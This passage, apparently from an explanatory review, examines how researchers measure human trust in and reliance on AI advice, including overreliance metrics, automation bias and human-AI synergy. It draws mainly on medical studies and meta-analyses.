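|---|---|---|---|
| How often the AI is right | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Ana's expectation | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Ben's expectation | 65% | 95% | 80% |

Ana and Ben have the same high average trust in the AI, and it equals the AI's true accuracy. But Ana is right about the AI's accuracy on both kinds of scan, while Ben is wrong by 30 percentage points on each. If each has time to double-check 100 scans, Ana will choose the rare conditions, which contain 35 of the AI's 40 errors, and Ben will choose the routine scans, which contain the other five.

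The example was easy to score because trust and accuracy were both percentages. Questionnaire scores share no unit with accuracy, so nobody can say whether an AI that is right 90% of the time deserves a trust rating of 5 or 6 out of 7. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) describe a common workaround, in which researchers vary the system's reliability and check whether trust rises and falls with it. This is a weak test because, as they point out, people could trust a perfect system slightly more than a nearly perfect one and still trust both far too little.

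Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to give trust scores an absolute meaning. They used the Human-Computer Trust Scale, in which people rate nine statements from 1 to 5, such as that the system is risky to interact with. Participants in two studies, of 711 and 227 people, watched a video about facial recognition for either policing or payments, filled in the scale, and then chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from none to complete. The researchers matched scores to descriptions and defined undertrust as a score up to 2.30, adequate trust as 2.31 to 3.60, and overtrust as 3.61 or above.

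These ranges do not measure calibration, because nothing in the procedure depends on how well the systems work. The researchers assumed that moderate trust is usually right and that complete trust is a warning sign. A person would therefore count as overtrusting an excellent system by giving it a 4, but as trusting a useless one adequately by giving it a 3. The upper boundary also separates individuals poorly. It lies just below the average score of the most trusting group, about 3.7, so if that group's scores were normally distributed, roughly four in ten of its members in the larger study would fall into the "adequate" range. Beltrão and colleagues offer the ranges only as a starting point for interpreting scores. An evaluator could use them to decide whom to interview, but not to certify that users trust a medical AI to the right degree.

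### Do trust scores predict good decisions?

Raees and Papangelis argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust is a general impression, while appropriate reliance depends on telling good advice from bad in each case. A user who never examines a system's advice may still give the system a high score if it tends to agree with them.

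Trust and reliance generally rise together, but the strength of the relationship varies widely, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship and others in which trust and behaviour did not match. In one of these, people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help, and their reported trust differed so much from their behaviour that the researchers described a "trust reliance paradox".

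Even if a trust score predicted exactly how often people follow advice, it would not show whether they follow it in the right cases, which is where Ana and Ben differ. To find that out, evaluators need measures that compare each decision with the correct answer, such as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The critics are right on this point, and a rise in trust after a redesign is no evidence that decisions have improved.

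Trust scores are still useful because low trust in an accurate system is an early warning that people may not use it, at least where they are free to ignore it. Lee and See conclude that people tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they don't. They cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits. Trust may also predict whether people are willing to keep using a system after trying it, but that is harder to establish, and Scharowski and colleagues call for studies that follow trust, distrust and behaviour over time.

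Questionnaires can also help explain disuse. If nurses ignore an alarm that is usually right, a log of their responses will show that they ignore it but not why. They may doubt its accuracy, not understand how it works, or suspect that the hospital bought it to cut staff. Asking them is the simplest way to find out, and the reason matters because a more accurate alarm would not ease a suspicion about staff cuts.

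## Reliance and overreliance

Researchers can measure how often people follow an AI's advice from a log of their decisions. To judge whether people were right to follow it, researchers also need to know what each person thought beforehand and which answer was correct. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. The experiments used several measures, which can give very different impressions of the same data.

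### Eight possible cases

In a sequential protocol, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe three ways of labelling them: the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians each answered sixteen dermatology questions alone and then with an AI's help. The study's published totals imply the following counts for each combination across its 736 decisions.

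| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Physicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 44 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 61 |
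| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 17 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 31 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 467 |

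The traditional labels depend only on the advice and the final answer. A person whose final answer is wrong has overrelied if the advice was wrong and underrelied if it was right, and any right final answer counts as appropriate reliance. Researchers can apply these labels without recording a first answer, so the labels also suit concurrent designs. But they group different events together. A physician who drops a correct diagnosis because of the AI and one who was already wrong before seeing a wrong answer are both labelled as overrelying. Most of the "appropriate reliance" in the table consists of 467 cases in which the physician already had the right answer and the AI agreed, so the physician may not have relied on the AI.

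Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed the appropriateness view to deal with this problem. It covers only the cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first, because only then can the choice between them decide the outcome. That leaves 219 of the physicians' 736 decisions. But advice can also do harm by agreeing with someone, and the appropriateness view leaves those cases out. In 44 cases the physician and the AI were both wrong and the physician stayed wrong. Some of those physicians might have reconsidered if the AI hadn't given them a wrong answer too.

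Researchers who take the dominance view, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Cabitza and colleagues, ask whether the technology's influence helps or harms people. Their labels for the eight combinations are confusing. For example, they say a physician who corrects a mistake by following good advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", although this is not overreliance in the usual sense. Only two of the 22 experiments took this view, while ten took each of the other two.

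### Why accuracy, agreement and switching are not enough

Raees and Papangelis excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Final accuracy was still the most common measure in the 22 experiments they kept, with 16 reporting it. Accuracy is even more dominant in medicine, where Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 language model studies, over 95% of which used it as the main measure.

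In their own study, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after the physicians saw the AI's answers. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. Very different patterns of reliance could have produced the same accuracy. The physicians corrected 110 of their own errors and finished with 608 right answers. They would have reached the same total if they had corrected 141 errors but given in every time the AI was wrong and they were right. They would also have reached it if they had corrected only 93 errors but resisted wrong advice every time. Physicians who always give in would be dangerous with a less accurate AI, but their accuracy in this study would have been the same.

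The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The physicians and the AI agreed on the right answer in 577 cases, or 78% of the total, but in 467 of these the physician had chosen that answer before seeing the advice. A high agreement rate may therefore mean that the AI's advice changed physicians' answers, or only that both were good at answering the questions independently. The rate also counts matching answers whether they are right or wrong.

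The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer, so it excludes cases where the two agreed from the start. Physicians switched in 127 of 219 disagreements (58%), leaving out the 44 cases in which they and the AI were both wrong and assuming that those who gave up a right answer took the AI's. Switching gained them 110 right answers and lost them 17, but the switch rate would be the same if those numbers were reversed.

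Five of the experiments measured the share of initial disagreements that end in a right answer. For the physicians this is (110 + 31) / 219, or 64%, again excluding cases in which the physician and the AI were both wrong. This measure is better than the switch rate, but it does not distinguish between correcting one's own errors and resisting the AI's. Physicians who corrected 141 errors and never resisted wrong advice would also score 64%.

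### Four formulas and what they count

The remaining measures separate the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong:

overreliance = cases in which the person ends up with the AI's wrong answer / all cases in which the AI is wrong

underreliance = cases in which the person ends up wrong although the AI is right / all cases in which the AI is right

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / all cases in which the person is first wrong and the AI right

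relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice / all cases in which the person is first right and the AI wrong

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) explains how to count cases for the last two. For example, a case counts in the denominator of RAIR if the person's first judgement was wrong and the advice was right, whatever the person did next. It also counts in the numerator, but only if the final judgement was right.

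For the physicians, RAIR was 110/171, or 64.3% (95% confidence interval 57% to 71%), and RSR was 31/48, or 64.6% (51% to 78%). The RSR estimate is less certain because the AI was seldom wrong. A more accurate AI gives people fewer chances to resist its errors, so a study needs more decisions to measure how well they do it.

Underreliance was 67/644, or 10%. Overreliance is harder to measure, because the questions were multiple choice and a physician could be wrong without agreeing with the AI. The AI was wrong in 92 cases, and the physicians ended up wrong in 61 of those. If they gave the AI's answer in all 61, overreliance was 66%. If they gave a different wrong answer in the 44 cases where they were wrong from the start, it was 17/92, or 18%. The traditional labels work better for questions with only two answers, where a physician and an AI who are both wrong must have given the same answer.

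Studies can also define overreliance as different fractions, so comparing them requires checking each one's numerator and denominator. In an appendix, Raees and Papangelis define it as the number of correct first answers that advice turned into wrong ones, divided by the number of all initial disagreements. By that formula, the physicians' overreliance was about 8%.

Chanda and colleagues report that the physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, but RSR counts only the 17 cases in which the AI's advice was wrong. In the other six, the AI had also given the right answer, and the physicians still changed theirs, perhaps because a citation looked weak or because they thought again. A hospital that wants to know how many right answers were lost after physicians saw the AI's answer should count all 23. If it wants to know how well its physicians resist bad advice, the relevant figure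 is 17 losses in 48 cases.

RAIR and RSR only make sense as a pair. People who always switch score 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and people who never switch score the reverse. If they toss a coin, they average 50% on each. All of them have a total of 100%, though none can tell good advice from bad, so what matters is how far the total exceeds 100%:

discrimination = RAIR + RSR − 100%

This equals the share of right advice that people switch to, minus the share of wrong advice that makes them give up a right answer. The physicians switched in 64.3% of the cases where they should have and 35.4% of those where they should not have, so they scored about 29 percentage points. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but far from reliably.

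In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher RAIR than explanations based only on features of the case, but to lower RSR than no explanation at all. Reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look helpful. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points but did not help people override wrong advice, which they did in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them.

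### Citations that persuade

The physicians' reliance differed sharply according to whether they judged that the passages the AI cited supported its answer:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

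Physicians who saw a supportive citation were more than twice as likely to accept a correction they needed as physicians who saw no support. They were also much more likely to give up a right answer, which they did in 15 of 23 cases. They switched to wrong answers almost as readily as to right ones, with a discrimination score of 12 percentage points, compared with 26 for physicians who saw no support.

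A passage can look convincing because it discusses the right disease or drug, even if it lacks the fact that would settle the question. Chanda and colleagues call the resulting problem "grounding miscalibration". They argue that an on-topic citation that does not establish the answer may be more dangerous than no support at all, because it makes the answer look verifiable. The physicians in this study had to rate every passage before they could continue, whereas busy doctors may read citations less carefully or not at all.

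The two RSR figures are uncertain because they rest on only 23 and 25 decisions. If four more physicians had kept their answers, the lower figure would have risen from 35% to 52%. The researchers also did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because they already half believed the answer. That belief would then explain both the rating and the switch. Chanda and colleagues propose settling this with an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely share their topic, and with no passages at all.

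### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to treat an automated suggestion as if it could not be wrong, and so stop looking for other evidence. It can cause omission errors, in which people miss a problem that the system failed to flag, and commission errors, in which they adopt a wrong suggestion. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, which can be an AI's estimate.

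*Stuck on Suggestions* looked for both among 28 pathology experts. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, which matters because genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour DNA. The experts judged twenty images alone, then the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a working AI system, so its mistakes were realistic. It was very accurate on about half the images and noticeably off on the rest.

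To count automation bias, the researchers classified each percentage estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, and wrong otherwise. They chose 25% because it is the threshold for one type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and made a right answer wrong in 38. The researchers counted those 38 cases, or 7% of all assisted estimates, as automation bias.

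At the threshold, then, siding with the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 with the AI's help, so reporting only the average error would have hidden the problem. In some of the 38 cases, though, the expert may have crossed the threshold for reasons unrelated to the AI, since such estimates vary a good deal and the study had no control group that repeated the task unaided.

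The 7% is also hard to compare with other results because it is a share of all assisted decisions, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The same calculation gives 2% (17/736) for the physicians in the dermatology study, but when they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer 35% of the time. A low rate of this kind may only mean that the AI was seldom wrong. An older review found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties, and for the same reason it is only weakly reassuring that the pathology result falls within that range.

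Time pressure did not change how often automation bias occurred, with 19 cases under the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (28 percentage points compared with 19), but this could be chance because there were few cases and the errors varied widely. There is firmer evidence that the experts gave the AI more weight under time pressure. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight of the AI's number rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. However, a ten-second countdown does not closely reproduce the pressure in a hospital laboratory, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

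Experts with longer careers moved less towards the AI's estimates. This protects them when the AI is wrong, but the researchers point out that it may also lead them to neglect good advice.

A randomised trial provides more direct evidence that bad advice affects decisions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 22 physicians received error-free recommendations from a language model and 22 received flawed ones. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Because the physicians were assigned at random, the flaws probably caused the gap. But the gap doesn't show that flawed advice was worse than no advice, since part of it may come from good advice helping the first group.

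### When following wrong advice is reasonable

If a doctor follows a well-tested AI over their own weak hunch about a case and the AI turns out to be wrong, the doctor has been unlucky but has not made an error of judgement. *Overreliance* seems the wrong word for this. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) therefore separates outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice proved right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was a sensible policy at the time. It recommends that researchers use the strategy-graded kind or drop the term "appropriate reliance".

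In the dermatology study, there were 219 decisions in which only the physician or only the AI was right at first, and the AI was right in 171 of them (78%). A physician who knew this but could not tell good advice from bad should have switched to the AI's answer whenever they disagreed. That policy has an RSR of zero, which looks like the worst kind of automation bias. Yet physicians who always gave the AI's answer would have been right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), compared with the 608 they got right using their own judgement.

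The same reasoning changes how to interpret the effect of the citations. When a citation looked supportive and only one of the two, physician or AI, was initially right, it was the AI in 121 of 144 cases. Switching to the AI's answer was therefore usually the better choice, and it gained physicians 93 right answers and lost them 15. When no citation looked supportive, the AI was still right in 50 of the 75 cases where only one was right. Physicians mostly kept their own answers in these cases, which preserved 23 right answers but left 33 errors uncorrected.

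Across the study, physicians kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct AI advice 61 times and gave up a right one after wrong advice 17 times. Chanda and colleagues call the second kind of error more dangerous, but a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient if the physician had it wrong from the start. The better argument for their view concerns responsibility, since the AI's advice probably caused most of the 17 errors, whereas in the other 61 cases the physician was wrong before the AI was involved. Both kinds of error deserve attention, but of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance.

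The objection applies to every measure that grades individual decisions by how they turned out: overreliance, underreliance, RAIR, RSR and the pathology study's 7%. A low RSR may mean that people accepted advice carelessly, or that they had no sign it was wrong and sensibly followed the more accurate party. The objection doesn't apply to final accuracy, which describes results without judging how people reached them. It doesn't apply to agreement rates, switch rates or weight of advice either, but only because these are calculated without reference to the right answer. The discrimination score is still useful for describing how well people separated good advice from bad, but a low score doesn't show whether the people were at fault or their information was too poor. The decision-theoretic definition of reliance is meant to separate these two causes by comparing how often people follow advice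 with how often an ideal decision-maker would.

Anchoring is open to the same objection. The average of two independent estimates of similar quality is usually more accurate than either, and *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research suggesting that moving about halfway towards such advice is generally rational, which is roughly what the experts did. The evidence for bias is that they still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although they moved less. But they could not know for certain which estimate was worse, though the smaller movement suggests that they often had some idea.

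Perfectly appropriate reliance does not guarantee good decisions either. *In Search of Verifiability* describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into a thousand categories and can always tell whether the AI is right. Both accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones, so their reliance is nearly perfect. Yet Avery can expect to get 82% of the images right and Blake only 55%, because after rejecting a wrong answer they still have to find the right one, and Avery is much better at that.

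### Evidence that contradicts the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians stop following an AI once there are signs that it is wrong. It reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, recruited online, who imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Each physician saw sixty patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

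The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Label | Patients given the drug | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
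| Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians) | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments. In the first, the drug worked equally well for everyone, but the average physician withheld it from about ten more patients with the low label than with the high label. At the programmed recovery rates, that means about five fewer recoveries.

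Following the labels also produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. At these treatment rates, a physician in the first experiment would see about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recover but 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" ones, solely because fewer of the second group received the drug. To notice this, the physician would have to compare only the treated patients in each group, which is hard to do while keeping count in their head.

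The physicians saw each label before they decided, so the experiments recorded no first answers, and RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated. The experiments also had no group that saw patients without labels, or with labels from a human expert. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels they did not present as an AI's work, so the effect may have little to do with AI. Physicians who thought the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more closely, which is another case where opinions about a system did not predict how people used it.

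Vinas and colleagues concede that the deference may have been reasonable. The disease and the drug were invented, so the physicians had no knowledge of their own to check the labels against. Nobody told them that the AI was experimental, and doctors learn to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of their first few decisions, but a less convincing one of the ratings they gave after sixty patients. In the second experiment, the average physician left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, yet the physicians rated the useless drug at 47 for that group. The AI's labels can't explain all of this, because they marked these patients as the ones the drug would help least. The labels more directly explain the further 20 points that the physicians gave the drug in the group marked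 as highly sensitive.

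## Whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy, also called complementary performance, means that the person with AI does better than either one alone. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians achieved augmentation but not synergy, because they gained about 12 percentage points with the AI's help but still scored about 5 points below the AI alone.

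The evidence an organisation needs depends on the choice it faces. A hospital that will leave diagnosis to its doctors in any case only needs to know whether the AI improves their work. A hospital that could hand the task to the AI, or that presents the doctor's check as a safeguard, needs evidence about synergy, which means that doctor and AI together do better than either alone. To test for synergy, researchers must also run the AI alone on the same cases.

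A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists judged 504 videos of lesions from real colonoscopies, with and without an AI's advice. The advice influenced them more when it was right than when it was wrong, and with it they did better than they had without it and better than the AI alone. The researchers attribute this to how the endoscopists weighed their own reliability against the AI's in each case.

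### The average across 420 papers

Experiments score performance in different units, so researchers who want to combine them need a common scale. A widely used one is Hedges' g:

g = (average with AI − average of the comparison) / pooled standard deviation × correction for small samples

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If people alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 75, g is about 0.5. The correction shrinks the result by less than 2% in a study of 50 people. When lower scores are better, as with errors or time, researchers reverse the sign, so a positive g always means the combination did better.

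Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by g = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outscored about 70% of people without it. But the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, with g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

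The second result comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. The others, more than 90% of the total, cannot show whether there was synergy. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because researchers compare it with the higher of two measured averages, which chance tends to inflate. If the person and the AI performed equally well, and each average came from 25 people or runs, the bias would be about 0.11 standard deviations, which could explain part of the shortfall but hardly all of it.

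An earlier analysis by the same team, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found similar results. It combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.23). The two analyses share almost no studies, so the shortfall is not limited to one generation of AI. It is unclear whether the shortfall has grown, because the newer analysis's confidence interval includes the earlier figure. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the combination outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often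 than expected.

In the 2026 analysis, the best predictor of augmentation was whether the person or the AI did better alone. People gained a lot only when the AI outperformed them. The AI's lead was mostly in decision-making tasks, while people and AI performed about equally when they had to create something. Augmentation and synergy were both higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Augmentation was also higher when the AI gave an explanation. Crowdworkers, the online workers who take part in many cheap experiments, gained less than other participants.

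These findings are leads for further experiments, because the features overlap across studies and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests. The link between divided labour and synergy (p = 0.031) would not be statistically significant after correcting for even two tests.

The averages are also a poor guide to any particular system. Sampling error explains only about 7% of the variation among the augmentation results and 6% among the synergy results, so most of the variation reflects real differences between experiments. The outcomes include speed, accuracy and creative quality, and the fields include education and programming as well as medicine. Removing eight outlying experiments out of 54 moved the synergy figure from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still a significant loss. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which may mean that some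 small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

Language models did nearly all of this review. They screened 15,495 records, read the full text of the promising ones, kept 420 papers and extracted the numbers. A model from a different company then rechecked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But finding no errors in 30 papers is consistent with errors in up to about one paper in ten, and two models can make the same mistake. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check and not a formal test of reliability.

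One possible reason for the lack of synergy is that participants rarely get the chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the studies behind the 2024 figures and found that most lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. There was tentative evidence that synergy was higher in the studies that gave this feedback.

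### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

A pooled average can show that combinations of people and AI fall short, but not where the loss arises. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to locate it. The usual definition of appropriate reliance is that people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, but the paper points out a contradiction: the same people can seem to rely on the AI both too little and too much. If people with AI do worse than the AI alone, they relied on it too little, because following it more often would have helped them. Yet when researchers apply the usual definition to such experiments, they often trace most of the loss to wrong advice that people accepted, which counts as overreliance.

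The contradiction arises because the usual definition grades each decision by an outcome that nobody knew at the time. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker, who doesn't know the outcome but does know how likely the person and the AI each are to be right, given everything visible in the case. The ideal decision-maker must choose between the person's own first answer and the AI's. The framework has four quantities:

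- The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the final answer is the AI's.
- The rational baseline is the score from always using the same source, whichever is better on average.
- The rational benchmark is the score the ideal decision-maker can expect from choosing case by case.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score anyone could expect at the reliance level that real people showed.

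The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the two sources can add. It serves as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Under the decision-theoretic definition, people overrely on the AI if they follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and underrely if they follow it less often.

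### A worked example

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each check the same 100 scans for fractures and disagree about 40 of them. In 16 of those 40, the patient has a metal implant, which the radiologist can easily see and which tends to mislead the AI.

| | Scans | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement, no implant | 24 | 3 | 21 |
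| Disagreement, implant | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 80 |

The AI is better on average, so the baseline is its 80 right answers. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in the 24 disagreements without an implant and the radiologist in the 16 with one. That gives 55 + 21 + 12 = 88 right answers, so combining the two can add at most 8 to the baseline.

The real radiologist follows the AI on 14 of the 24 scans and 6 of the 16, chosen at random within each group. She can expect 14 × 21/24 + 10 × 3/24 = 13.5 right answers in the first group and 6 × 4/16 + 10 × 12/16 = 9 in the second. With the 55 scans that both got right, her expected score is 77.5. This is augmentation, since she scores 70 alone, but the AI scores 80 alone.

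Her reliance level is 20/40, or 50%, below the ideal of 24/40, or 60%, so she underrelies by the decision-theoretic definition. Someone who followed the AI 20 times and chose those cases as well as possible would pick all 20 from the group without implants and could expect 55 + 20 × 21/24 + 4 × 3/24 + 12 = 85.

Her reliance loss is therefore (88 − 85)/8 = 3/8, and her discrimination loss is (85 − 77.5)/8 = 7.5/8. They add up to more than 1 because she scored below the baseline. Teaching her that implants mislead the AI would address the discrimination loss, which is the larger of the two, while urging her to trust the AI more would address only the reliance loss.

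She follows the AI less than she should, but an evaluator who compared her overreliance and underreliance rates, the usual measures, would warn her against following it too much. The AI is wrong about 20 scans, and she can expect to end up with its wrong answer on 11.25 of them, so her overreliance rate is 56%. It is right about the other 80, and she can expect to be wrong about 11.25 of those, so her underreliance rate is 14%. Even the ideal decision-maker would have an overreliance rate of 40%, because both sources are wrong about five scans and the AI is wrong about three others on which it was the better bet.

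Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from earlier experiments. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better at the task than they were. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even perfect use of the AI could hardly have produced synergy.

In another experiment, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. The original study suggested that explanations may have led people to rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would, but this caused little of the shortfall. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

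The method works only with an independent first answer, and it assumes that the final answer must be the person's or the AI's, so someone who finds a third answer when both are wrong gets no credit. The benchmark is also hard to estimate if every case is unique. A simple estimate assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows every outcome. In the fracture example, this would raise the benchmark from 88 to 95 and count errors that nobody could have foreseen against the radiologist. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate for their main results, then confirmed their conclusions with a stricter one that groups similar cases.

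Before anyone uses the AI, an evaluator can estimate the baseline and the benchmark by collecting separate answers from people and the AI on the same cases. If the two are close, a better screen design or more training will not produce much synergy.

### Three trials with physicians

Randomised trials have compared physicians alone, language models alone and the two together. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases drawn from real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Graders who did not know which group each answer came from scored the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

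The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but it had the advantage of instructions that the researchers had refined over several rounds, while the physicians wrote their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, notes that the confidence interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, and that the trial tested none of the proposed reasons why physicians did not benefit from the model.

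A second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested decisions about patient care, which often have no single right answer. How to manage a lump in the lung, for example, depends partly on whether the patient is likely to come back for a follow-up scan. The researchers randomly assigned 92 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 on five cases that revealed information in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7% on average.

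The physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and wrote longer answers. The graders gave points for good suggestions and took none away for bad ones, so longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced the GPT-4 group's advantage to 3.7 points. The groups differed little on a separate rating of potential harm.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), reused the diagnostic cases from the 2024 trial to test a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with physicians. The physician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and 43 gave their own first. Those who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, while the others averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards.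 The final scores of the two groups did not differ significantly.

| | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 trial (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Patient management, 2025 trial (means) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, 2026 trial (means) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |

The 2026 trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's opinion, so their gain of 7 points may include the benefit of thinking again. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the collaborative design rather than a better model. That is plausible, but they didn't test ordinary GPT-4 alongside their own version, and their physicians had more experience with such tools than those in the 2024 trial.

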